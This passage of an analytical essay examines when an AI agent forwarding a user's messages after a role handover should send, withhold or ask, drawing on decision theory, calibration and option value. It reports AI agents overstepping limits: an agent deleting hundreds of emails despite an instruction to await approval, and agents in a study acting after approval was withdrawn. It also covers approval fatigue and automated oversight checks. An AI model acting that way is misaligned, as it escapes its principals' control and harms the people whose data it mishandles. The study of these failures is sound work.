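The rule also requires *q* to be calibrated, meaning that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. If the agent puts role intent at 0.9 for a hundred messages, about ninety should have role intent. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that they never are in practice.

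Wang and colleagues show how much a decision rule's results depend on the confidence estimates it uses. When AMV-Guard used the agent's raw confidence, it approved 99.17 per cent of the actions proposed in a single pass and let through harmful ones in 65.83 per cent of cases, almost as many as a policy that always acts. The researchers then used past cases with known outcomes to convert raw confidence into more realistic probabilities. With those, the same rule approved 33.33 per cent of the actions and let through no harmful ones.

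Even after that correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 8 percentage points, down from 32. That gap makes no difference to a headcount sheet with *q* at 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, but for the treatment notes it is eighty times the 0.1 per cent chance of error that the threshold allows.

Confirming such a low error rate takes a long record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If *n* patients take a drug and none suffers a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*. To show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agent therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through that many without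 a mistake. A single error raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700.

The headcount sheet's threshold is 0.5, so five correct deliveries in a row would meet the same standard of proof. An agent that was right only half the time would get five in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

The 3,000 cases must also all be messages that the agent rated at 0.999 or higher, and somebody has to know what the principal meant in each one. Drug regulators apply the rule to subgroups of patients too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and each kind of message the agent handles likewise needs its own count. Thousands of correctly delivered headcount sheets don't show that it can be trusted with medical notes. At one note a month, Amina would need 250 years to build the record by herself. A developer could pool cases from thousands of users, but a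 new version of the model may behave differently, and the count would have to start again.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly people looked for harm. Since misdirected notes can go unnoticed, somebody would have to ask the principals about each message, which would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

The clean result in ToolSandbox also comes from too few cases to settle the matter. AMV-Guard approved an action in about 265 of 600 cases in each run, and the three runs repeated the same cases, so they can't be combined into a larger sample. Even if we treat those approvals as a random sample, the rule of three only shows that the harm rate is probably below about 1.1 per cent, which is eleven times the rate required for the treatment notes.

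An agent with a short record may still be reliable. After 100 correct deliveries, the upper limit on its error rate is 3 per cent, but the true rate may be far lower. The agent just doesn't have enough evidence to justify sending a message when the required confidence is 0.999. Wang and colleagues deal with this problem partly by keeping the estimated chance that a stored fact is wrong at 1 per cent or higher until the fact is checked. With a similar limit, Amina's agent could never be more than 99 per cent sure from its own reading of the evidence. If *k* is 1, it would have to ask about every message for which *D* is above 100.

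### A fixed rule or a computed threshold?

Amina or her company could avoid the calculation by giving the agent a fixed rule, such as "after a handover, never send health information to the new person without asking". The agent then only needs to recognise health information and notice a handover, without an estimate of *D* or a calibrated *q*. Amina can also understand the rule and tell when the agent has broken it, which is much harder with a probability that she can't see.

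The fixed rule makes the agent ask some unnecessary questions. Suppose the agent handles 100 notes, with *D* at 1,000 and *k* at 1, and rates role intent at 0.9995 for each. If those ratings are accurate, sending all the notes without asking has an expected loss of 50, compared with 100 under the fixed rule. If the agent is right only 99 per cent of the time, sending them without asking has an expected loss of 1,000, while the fixed rule's is still 100. The rule therefore adds 50 to the expected loss if the agent's confidence is justified, but reduces it by 900 if it isn't. Until someone has the 3,000-case record needed to tell which is true, the fixed rule seems better for treatment notes.

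It would be a poor one for the headcount sheet. An agent that is 95 per cent sure loses 0.1 on average by sending the sheet and 1 by asking. Overconfidence hardly matters either, because even if the agent were right only 60 per cent of the time, sending would lose 0.8 on average, which is still less than asking.

Fixed rules still involve judgements about cost. Horvitz let LookOut's users either state how much each outcome mattered to them or set the two thresholds directly, and he noted that a threshold set directly still implies a view of the costs. If Amina tells her agent to send anything it is 95 per cent sure about, and a question costs 1, she has in effect set *D* at 20 for everything from a changed physiotherapy appointment to a psychiatric report, which she probably wouldn't do if someone asked her to choose the number.

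The fixed rule does worst when waiting is dangerous. Take the warning that a new drug may cause blackouts, when Amina drives for work. Let *D* be 1,000 and *W* 5,000, and let *k* be 500 because she might drive before she answers. Under the computed threshold, the agent should send if *q* is at least 0.5, but under the fixed rule it must wait for her reply. Whoever writes the rule can add an exception for danger to life, but must think of it in advance, and each exception makes the rule harder to remember and check.

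AMV-Guard combines the two approaches. It lets the agent proceed only if the expected loss is below a fixed limit and the chance of serious harm is no more than 5 per cent. It then calculates whether another check is worthwhile. The 5 per cent limit alone would let the agent send a treatment note at *q* = 0.96, with an expected loss of 40, so the limit on expected loss has to be low enough to stop it.

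Amina's agent could reasonably apply a fixed rule to a short list of material, such as health, pay and disciplinary matters, with an exception for emergencies, and use a computed threshold for everything else. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrongly set loss "silently moves the boundary between proceeding and declining", and recommend documenting and auditing losses that people supply by hand. Amina could do that herself if the agent showed her the value of *D* it used for each message it sent without asking.

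## Does irreversibility call for more caution than the size of the loss?

Once Omar has read a note meant for Joan, nobody can make him forget it. Many people would conclude that the agent should be more cautious about sending the note than the size of *D* alone warrants. Economists have studied this intuition since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about wilderness, and have worked out when it is right.

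### Why it can pay to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land that can't be restored afterward. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. The owner doesn't know at first what the land will be worth developed or preserved, but finds out at the start of the second period. Preserving the land in the first period lets the owner use that information to choose between preservation and development in the second, whereas developing it immediately commits the owner to development in both.

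Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year, and economists call it the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarise it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, writing that someone who expects more information before a later choice will take a more reversible position today. Their experiment strongly supported this as a description of how people choose.

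Option value is the average gain from being able to choose after new information arrives instead of before. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Preserving it yields a total of 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while converting it to farmland later yields 140 in either case. Someone who waits can get 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 if it is ordinary, whereas someone who commits to preservation now gets only 60 if it is ordinary.

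For any two choices with uncertain values *A* and *B*, the general rule is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] ≥ max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The left side is the average result of choosing after learning, and the right side is the best average result of choosing before. Option value is the difference, so it is never negative. Fisher adds that it doesn't depend on disliking risk. It does depend on learning something, because postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker will know no more later.

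### Waiting two days for Amina

Suppose the agent puts *q* at 0.98, *D* is 100, and never sending the note causes a loss of 10 if Amina meant the role. Amina is in hospital but will certainly answer in two days. Each day of delay causes a loss of 0.5 if she meant the role and none if she meant Joan. The table gives the expected losses for this case and two variations.

| Action | Mistake is permanent, answer in two days | Mistake can be undone for 10 in total, answer in two days | Mistake is permanent, no answer coming |
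|---|---|---|---|
| Send now | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Never send | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Wait two days, then decide | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.98 |

An agent that considered only sending the note or never sending it would send it, because 0.98 is above the threshold of 100/110, or about 0.91. If the agent can also wait, waiting is the best choice. But if someone could undo a mistaken disclosure with a total loss of 10, including all harm done in the meantime, the agent should send the note immediately and have the disclosure undone if it proves mistaken.

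The middle column would be the same if the disclosure were permanent but did only 10 units of harm, because the result depends on how much harm the mistake does in the end. Irreversibility matters a great deal in the first column because it keeps that harm at 100, but an agent that sets *D* at 100 has already taken it into account.

### Does a permanent harm deserve an extra penalty?

A cautious designer might still want to add a penalty for irreversibility to the expected loss from sending. Splitting up the advantage of keeping the choice open, as Traeger (2013) does in *What's the Option?*, helps show what that penalty would do.

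The value of waiting has two parts. The first is the value of learning. The loss from waiting is 2.98 without an answer and 0.98 with one, so the answer is worth 2.0. The second is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything. The loss is 9.8 if the agent never sends and 2.98 if it sends two days late, so this part is worth 6.82. Traeger shows that acting now is best only if its advantage over never acting exceeds the sum of the two parts. Sending now reduces the loss by 7.8 compared with never sending, which is less than 8.82, so the agent should wait.

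The value of learning here equals (1 − *q*)*D*, the expected harm from sending now, so adding it as a penalty counts that harm twice. If *q* is 0.992, the expected loss is 0.8 from sending and 0.992 from waiting, so the agent should send. The penalty raises the apparent loss from sending to 1.6, and the agent wrongly waits.

The penalty isn't much use to an agent that hasn't listed waiting as an option, either. At *q* = 0.98 it makes the apparent loss from sending 4.0 instead of 2.0, which is still below 9.8, so the agent sends the note anyway. Adding waiting to the list fixes the mistake, whereas a larger penalty might only make the agent withhold the note for good. The OECD chapter makes a similar point by quoting a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which says that for someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions, calculating option value "would be redundant because the best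 decision is already known".

The rule for whether to send, withhold or ask already accounts for waiting, because *k* includes the delay before Amina replies. A separate penalty for irreversibility would double-count there too.

Getting *D* right may also matter more than option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth made considerably more difference. In a small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, however, the 158 respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvements. The chapter found too few studies to generalise.

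### When waiting gains nothing

If no answer is coming, the agent loses 0.98 by waiting and then faces the same choice with the same *q*. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says that a permanent investment should go ahead only when deferring it costs more than the information is worth. If there is a fixed chance each day that Amina will reply, waiting another day is worthwhile as long as that chance is above about one in four, because the extra day adds 0.49 to the loss on average and an answer reduces it by 2.0.

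Delay can have irreversible effects too. The OECD chapter makes this point about global warming, where money spent on controls can't be recovered, but warming that happens while governments wait for better science can't be undone either. If Omar has to submit Amina's sick-pay form tomorrow, waiting two days to send the note has an expected loss of 9.8, the same as never sending it. Sending it now has an expected loss of 2.0, so the agent should do that. An agent that penalised only irreversible actions would overlook the irreversible effects of doing nothing.

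### Can the effect fail?

Epstein proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that the effect holds when the choice is between a completely irreversible act and keeping all options open. Better information can help only someone who still has a choice, so it makes waiting more attractive without changing the value of acting now. The choice between sending a whole note and holding it is of this kind.

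The irreversibility effect can fail when the choice is about how much to do rather than whether to act. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides money between spending and saving, and will learn more about the return on savings before the next decision. Money spent is gone, so the effect suggests that this person should save more now. But better information also makes the savings more useful later, so the person can afford to spend more today. The outcome depends on a parameter that reflects, among other things, how much the person dislikes uneven spending. The prospect of information increases saving if the parameter is below 1, reduces it if the parameter is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1.

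Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product that may prove toxic and whose damage depends on total consumption over time. Expected scientific progress justifies reducing consumption early only under conditions they call "quite restrictive but plausible".

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that real exceptions are rare. In another of Epstein's models, a firm buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price sometimes makes the firm buy more machines and sometimes fewer, which looks like a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues argue that the firm is choosing flexibility in both cases. Fewer machines let the firm vary its output more if workers can easily replace machines; otherwise, more machines do.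 The three authors accept the savings example as a real exception but a special one, because the effect holds when benefits simply add up over time.

The agent's expected losses usually add up in this way, but disclosures can reveal more together than separately. Suppose the June note names Amina's clinic and the July note names her drug, and Omar could work out the diagnosis only from both. If Amina will answer before July, the agent can still stop the second note, so the prospect of her answer makes sending the first less risky and is a reason to send more in June.

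### The case for extra caution

There are better arguments for caution than permanence alone. The first is that *D* is uncertain and can occasionally be enormous. If a wrongly sent note usually does 100 units of harm, but one in a hundred does 10,000 because it spreads or someone loses a job, the average is 199. At *q* = 0.992, an agent that uses the typical figure will expect to lose 0.8 and send the note. The true expected loss is about 1.6, so it should wait. The penalty produced the same change, but here the change is correct because the extra harm is real. If nobody can estimate how bad the worst cases are, a fixed rule for health information is safer than any average.

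Agents also repeat their mistakes. A colleague who misreads Amina's instruction misdirects her notes, but a model that misreads such instructions may misdirect notes for thousands of principals. If the risk for each message is unchanged, a thousand messages have a thousand times the expected loss, but the best choice for each stays the same. The bigger problem is that the mistakes can all happen at once, before anyone learns from the first.

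If the developer can find out whether the model's reading is right only by sending messages, sending a few may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Suppose a developer has 1,000 messages like Amina's and is 98 per cent sure that the model's reading is right for all of them. Sending all 1,000 has an expected loss of 2,000. Sending ten and holding the rest for two days, then acting on what happened, has an expected loss of about 990. This works only if the developer learns of wrong deliveries within those two days, and successors often have no reason to report them.

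The third argument concerns people who never agreed to the risk. Amina chose to use an agent and saves time by doing so, but her sister, whose medical tests the note mentions, had no say and gains nothing. That is a good reason to give harm to the sister more weight than the same harm to Amina. The same reason would apply to a harm the sister could reverse with six months of effort, so the extra weight belongs in *D* rather than in a charge for irreversibility. Permanence does make her position worse, since nobody can fully make up for exposing her without her consent.

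All three arguments support a higher *D* or less trust in *q*. A designer who doubts the agent's estimates could reasonably add a crude safety margin, but should describe it as one and expect it to cause harm when Amina can't answer and Omar needs the note.

### Steps that keep the choice open

An agent can wait only if its design allows it to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, include sent messages among the actions an agent may be unable to reverse, and argue that tests based on completed tasks reward agents for guessing. They propose a pause that blocks the agent's next action, identifies what is missing and leads to a way of resolving it, without abandoning the task. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and usability on authorised scenarios was 75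 to 92 per cent.

The agent can sometimes do better than waiting silently by taking a smaller step first. In Amina's case, *q* is again 0.98 and an answer comes in two days, so waiting silently has an expected loss of 0.98. The other figures below are invented.

The agent can send Omar a notice without the contents, telling him that Amina may have something for him and that he can ask if anything is urgent. This makes him more likely to speak up before a deadline. If the notice halves the harm from delay and does 3 units of harm when Amina meant Joan, the expected loss is 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55. But Omar still learns that Amina has business with HR that her agent won't simply send, and he may guess that she is ill, has a complaint or is about to resign. If his guess would do more than about 25 units of harm, silence is better. The agent must also keep the secret out of the subject line, since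 a file name like "oncology letter" reveals most of the contents.

With a delayed send, the agent tells Amina that the note will go to Omar on Thursday unless she objects. Omar learns nothing until then. Unlike waiting for an answer, this treats her silence as permission, which is dangerous when she is in hospital. If she misses the warning, she suffers both the delay and the original risk. With these numbers, a delayed send is better than sending immediately only if she has more than a 49 per cent chance of seeing the warning in time.

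The agent can send Omar a link to the note and cancel it if Amina says she meant Joan. If she meant the role, Omar can read the note whenever he needs it, so there is no delay. If the chance that he opens it within two days is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.6. If that chance is above 49 per cent, waiting silently is better. Even without opening the link, Omar can see who sent it and when, and often a title or preview, so the agent should use a neutral title and turn previews off. If the link is cancelled, he can also tell that Amina or her agent reconsidered.

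**Splitting the message.** The agent sends Omar the dates of Amina's absence and holds back the diagnosis, the side effects and the news about her sister. Suppose sending the dates avoids four-fifths of the loss from delay but does 5 units of harm if she meant Joan. The expected loss is about 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, lower than for any of the other steps. Dates can still reveal a lot. A few days off every third week look like a course of treatment, and a hospital address may include the department's name. Adding "More details to follow" would reveal that the agent is holding something back. The agent should write a new message instead of trimming the old one, because a forwarded email may include the whole earlier conversation.

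## Whom should the agent ask, and what does asking cost?

So far *k* has been a single number, but asking Amina a question has several drawbacks. It interrupts her, and she has to remember what she meant in January. Nobody receives the note while the agent waits, and the delay does harm if she meant the note for whoever holds the post. Each question also makes her a little less likely to read the next one carefully, and it can reveal information to whoever sees it.

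Suppose the cost of asking, *k*, is 0.3 for the interruption, 0.5 for each day of delay and 0.2 for the lost attention. If Amina answers the next day, *k* is 1. If she is in hospital and answers after nine days, *k* is 5, and 4.5 of that is delay. A shorter question would hardly help then, and the agent would do better to ask someone else or to have asked earlier.

Asking Amina reveals nothing to anyone else if only she sees the question, so the agent has to choose a private channel. If "Should Omar get your oncology letter?" appears on her phone while it is on a meeting-room table, people nearby can read it. Email is no safer if a colleague is covering her inbox.

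### Who could answer?

Amina is the only person who knows what she meant. Omar is easier to reach, but if the agent asks him whether he should have her treatment notes, he learns that she is having treatment, just as he would from a notice without the contents. His answer also wouldn't help much, because he can explain what the HR office needs but doesn't know what Amina wanted when Joan ran it.

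Suppose learning about the treatment does a fifth of the harm of reading the note, or 200 units if *D* is 1,000. If the agent is 95 per cent sure of role intent, asking Omar has an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10 from the disclosure alone. Withholding the note has a smaller expected loss, 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if *W* is 10, so the agent shouldn't ask him even if his answer were certain to be right.

Omar may also reply "Yes, send me everything", but that is his wish, not Amina's. Chen and colleagues list the risk that an assistant built around one user can treat another person's words as the user's own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text or in the output of a tool such as an email program. Omar's reply can change the agent's estimate of *q*, but it can't replace Amina's instruction.

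Joan is a better person to ask about the notes. She has read five months of them and knows whether she and Amina are friends. But if she now works for a competitor, the agent shouldn't ask her about the headcount sheet, because quoting a few lines to explain the question could disclose company business.

| Person asked | About the treatment notes | About the headcount sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | Knows the answer and learns nothing new | Knows the answer and learns nothing new |
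| Omar | Learns that she is ill, and knows only what his office needs | Learns nothing he may not know, and can say whether he needs it |
| Joan, now at a competitor | Learns little, and knows how close they are | May learn company business |
| A colleague of Amina's | May learn that she is ill, and may only be guessing | Learns little, and may know who usually gets it |

The agent can sometimes look something up instead of asking. The company's absence procedure probably names the person who needs the dates of a hospital stay, and the agent can read it without revealing the stay to anyone. But the agent can't learn from the procedure whether Amina was also confiding in Joan.

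### When Amina can't answer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, recommends that an approval prompt make clear what happens if the user doesn't respond, and that the agent pause in that case rather than proceed. That is the right advice for most treatment notes. But pausing withholds the note, which could be the worst choice for the warning about blackouts.

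Amina could avoid some of this by naming someone else for the agent to ask, such as her sister, who already knows about the illness and may know whether Joan is a friend. Amina has to make that choice herself, because if the agent chose, it would be deciding who learns that she is ill.

If Amina has left the company, the agent should handle her two instructions differently. The headcount sheet was part of her job, so her successor can say who should get it, but her successor should not be told about her treatment. Role intent is also less plausible for the instruction about the notes, since HR no longer has any leave to arrange for her. She may still want Joan to have the notes, and the agent can ask her at a private address if it still has access to one.

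### When approval becomes a habit

An answer helps only if the person has read the question. Much of the evidence on whether people do comes from programming agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

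An experiment described in the later article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a reason to favour this result, because it was arguing for an automated check to replace the prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better, but they would probably also catch fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

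Doctors get into a similar habit with prescribing software. They dismiss warnings, whereas programmers approve commands, but both are giving the answer that lets them get back to work. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

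Some people stop answering an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear.

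To see what habitual approval does to an answer, suppose the agent asks "Shall I send this note to Omar?" and Amina says yes without reading a fraction *h* of the time. Otherwise she reads the question and answers correctly. After a yes, the probability of role intent is

*q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*)

The table starts from *q* = 0.95 and *D* = 1,000.

| Share of questions Amina approves unread | Probability of role intent after a yes | Expected loss from sending |
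|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 25.6 |
| 86.4%, the share of testers who let the command through | 95.7% | 43.5 |

In the last row, the agent learns almost nothing from Amina's approval. Withholding the note has an expected loss of just under 10, so if she approves more than about 19 per cent of questions unread, the agent should withhold the note even after she says yes. That would infuriate a principal who had read the question. The agent would do better to ask a question she can't approve by reflex, such as "Is this for Joan or Omar?"

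Some evidence suggests that the form of a question matters. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans probably need more correction than commands do, so users' attention may explain only part of the gap. Amina's question is also easier to read than a line of code, provided it names the recipient and describes the note's contents.

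The agent should also be wary of treating past approvals as evidence. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. If Amina has approved six deliveries to Omar in a row, she may have meant the role, or she may have been too busy to check each request.

These findings also give a rough estimate of the harm one question does by reducing attention. The testers' detection rate fell by about 12 percentage points over some 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. If Amina's attention fell at that rate, each unnecessary question would add 0.0024 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.12 to the expected loss from the next serious question, slightly more than the 0.1 from sending a headcount sheet without asking. Her attention probably recovers when questions are weeks apart, so the real figure may be much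 lower. Still, an agent that asks about everything could easily do more harm than good.

Developers have therefore tried to reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the agent may act freely, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. When OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, needs to leave its sandbox, it can send the request to a second model for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions in which manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The second model refused seven of those actions, and only three led to a question for the user.

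A sandbox doesn't help Amina much, because sending a message means leaving it. Microsoft's approach is closer to what she needs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the company told American officials that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Under the threshold rule, an agent should also ask in roughly these cases, where *D* is high or *q* is intermediate.

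### Asking once and asking early

At *q* = 0.95, a question about one headcount sheet isn't worth its cost. But Omar will be due twelve sheets over the next year. If Amina meant Joan and nobody corrects the agent, all twelve go to the wrong person, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 12 × 2 = 1.2. One question at the handover, at a cost of 1, is then worthwhile. For *n* messages that one answer would settle, the threshold for sending without asking is

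*q* ≥ 1 − *k*/(*nD*)

With these numbers it is about 0.958, compared with 0.5 for a single sheet. But if Omar or Joan would correct the agent after the first delivery, asking prevents only the harm from one sheet, and the agent should send the sheet without asking.

How long an answer stays useful depends on how the agent words the question. If the agent asks "Shall I send these to Omar?" and Amina says yes, it will face the same ambiguity when Omar leaves. If it asks "Should this go to whoever holds the post, or stay with Joan?", her answer also covers the next handover.

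January was the easiest time to ask that question, because Amina was already talking to the agent, her reasons were fresh, and no message had to wait. Suppose the burden of asking then would have been 0.1. Many instructions are completed without a handover, so asking in January reduces the expected burden only if the chance of needing to ask later is high enough. If the burden of asking later would be 1, that chance must exceed 10 per cent. If Amina is likely to be in hospital and the burden would be 5, the chance need only exceed 2 per cent.

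An agent that asked this about every job title would train her to stop reading its questions. It could save the question for standing instructions about health, pay or discipline, and skip it when she wants one email sent to the landlord this afternoon. Her answer might also change, because in January she doesn't know who will succeed Joan, and she may feel differently if it is someone she has quarrelled with.

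The agent can save questions that aren't urgent and ask them together. If it has three small doubts on Tuesday, it can raise them all on Friday, as long as the three-day delay does less harm than two more interruptions would.

### When an old answer no longer fits

Suppose Amina says at the end of June that Omar can have the notes because he is arranging her leave. Her answer covers the July note, which gives the dates of her next hospital stay. The August note mentions a psychiatric admission and her sister's test results. The recipient and the subject are the same, but she probably wasn't thinking of information like this when she answered.

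Automated reviewers make this mistake as well. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through and found that, in most cases, the check had detected the danger but accepted something that only looked like consent, such as approval of a similar earlier action. Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), also found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

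People who are tired of prompts also tend to give permissions that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of those rules allowed practically any command. Amina's equivalent would be "Send Omar whatever he needs."

The agent can guard against this by recording what kind of information Amina's answer covered, whose it was and what Omar needed it for. When a new note goes beyond that, her old answer is still evidence, but the agent should work out *q* and *D* again. In August it might put *q* at 0.9 and *D* at 1,000, and ask. But if it treats every change of wording as a new case, she will be answering the same question every month.

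### What developers' rules require

OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be hard to reverse, and wants its models to take extra care with such actions. It also wants them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", but this doesn't specify when they should ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. For Amina's agent, the missing detail is the recipient, and the side effects depend on who that is.

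OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes permission levels that range from asking before the model reads anything to allowing every supported action. It lists sending an email and sharing health information among the actions that may need additional review. When ChatGPT asks for approval, some users can choose "Always allow", but OpenAI doesn't offer this for actions that require additional safety review, or to members of workspaces that an organisation manages. That restriction would help prevent one hurried approval from applying to every later treatment note.

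Anthropic has moved towards having its assistant Claude ask fewer questions. According to *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before sending an email or sharing a file, except in Auto mode. In that mode, it can go ahead unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Anthropic's earlier wording had no exception for Auto mode. An update of 22 October 2026 announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so most sessions there may soon fall under the exception.

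Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. In the experiment with paid testers, its automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 per cent. But a note to the head of HR at the correct address doesn't look wrong the way a dangerous command does, so an automated check can't tell that Amina meant Joan unless something in her instructions or her mail suggests it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers its browser agent, advises users to stay close or switch to manual approval for "messages sent as you".

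These settings mostly sort actions by type, which is a rough guide to *D*. An email about Amina's treatment would trigger the same question whether it was going to Joan in May or to Omar in June. Amina would have to notice the new name herself, which she couldn't do if the prompt showed only "head of HR".

### Why the rule to ask has to last

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

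The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was too big for the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. By her account, the software compressed the earlier text to make room, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. She wasn't sure this explanation was complete. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

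Amina's agent can fail in the same way over a longer period. Her instructions date from January, so by June they are among the oldest text it has. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know what was removed. No error message appears when an instruction is lost this way. If the agent loses the rule to ask before sending health information to a new person, it will send the August note without asking. If it loses Amina's answer that the notes should stay with Joan, it will look up the head of HR in the directory and find Omar.

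The rule and her answers therefore need to be stored outside the conversation, and the agent needs to check them before every delivery under the instruction. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system of this kind. The owner signs a set of rules, which a separate service stores as numbered versions that the agent can't alter. Before each action, the service checks it against the current rules, the agent's permissions and a description of what the action does on the receiving site. The strictest result applies, so if one check requires human review, the other two can't override it. During long-running, repeated tasks, the service keeps the rules up to date, and the owner can still withdraw permission.

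Such a service could have stopped Yue's agent even after compaction, because her rule covered every action and was easy to check. Amina's rule is harder to enforce, because the service has to check whether the August note contains health information and whether Omar was head of HR when she gave the instruction. If the agent labels the message "monthly update to HR", the service may not apply the rule, even with its wording intact.

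## How well can current agents meet this standard?

To use the threshold at the end of June, Amina's agent must first notice that Omar has replaced Joan. It must then estimate which of the two Amina meant, work out what the note would reveal to its reader, weigh the two possible errors by the harm each would do, and hold the note back if it isn't sure enough. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, or similar ones, but in separate experiments and on different models.

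### Noticing that something has changed

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when they lose permission for an action they are already preparing. Agents built on five models worked through 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record or service. Their instructions allowed this final action only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, whoever controlled the approval or one of the conditions changed it, for example by withdrawing the approval. Each model ran in three setups: with no signal of the change, with a factual notice alongside the result of its most recent step, and with a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent took the action anyway.

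| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused some of its runs as possible cyber misuse.

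Santos-Grueiro calls these events owner changes, meaning that the owner of a fact has changed that fact, not that a new person has taken over a role. The experiment therefore measures how agents respond to change in general, and a handover could be easier or harder for them to spot.

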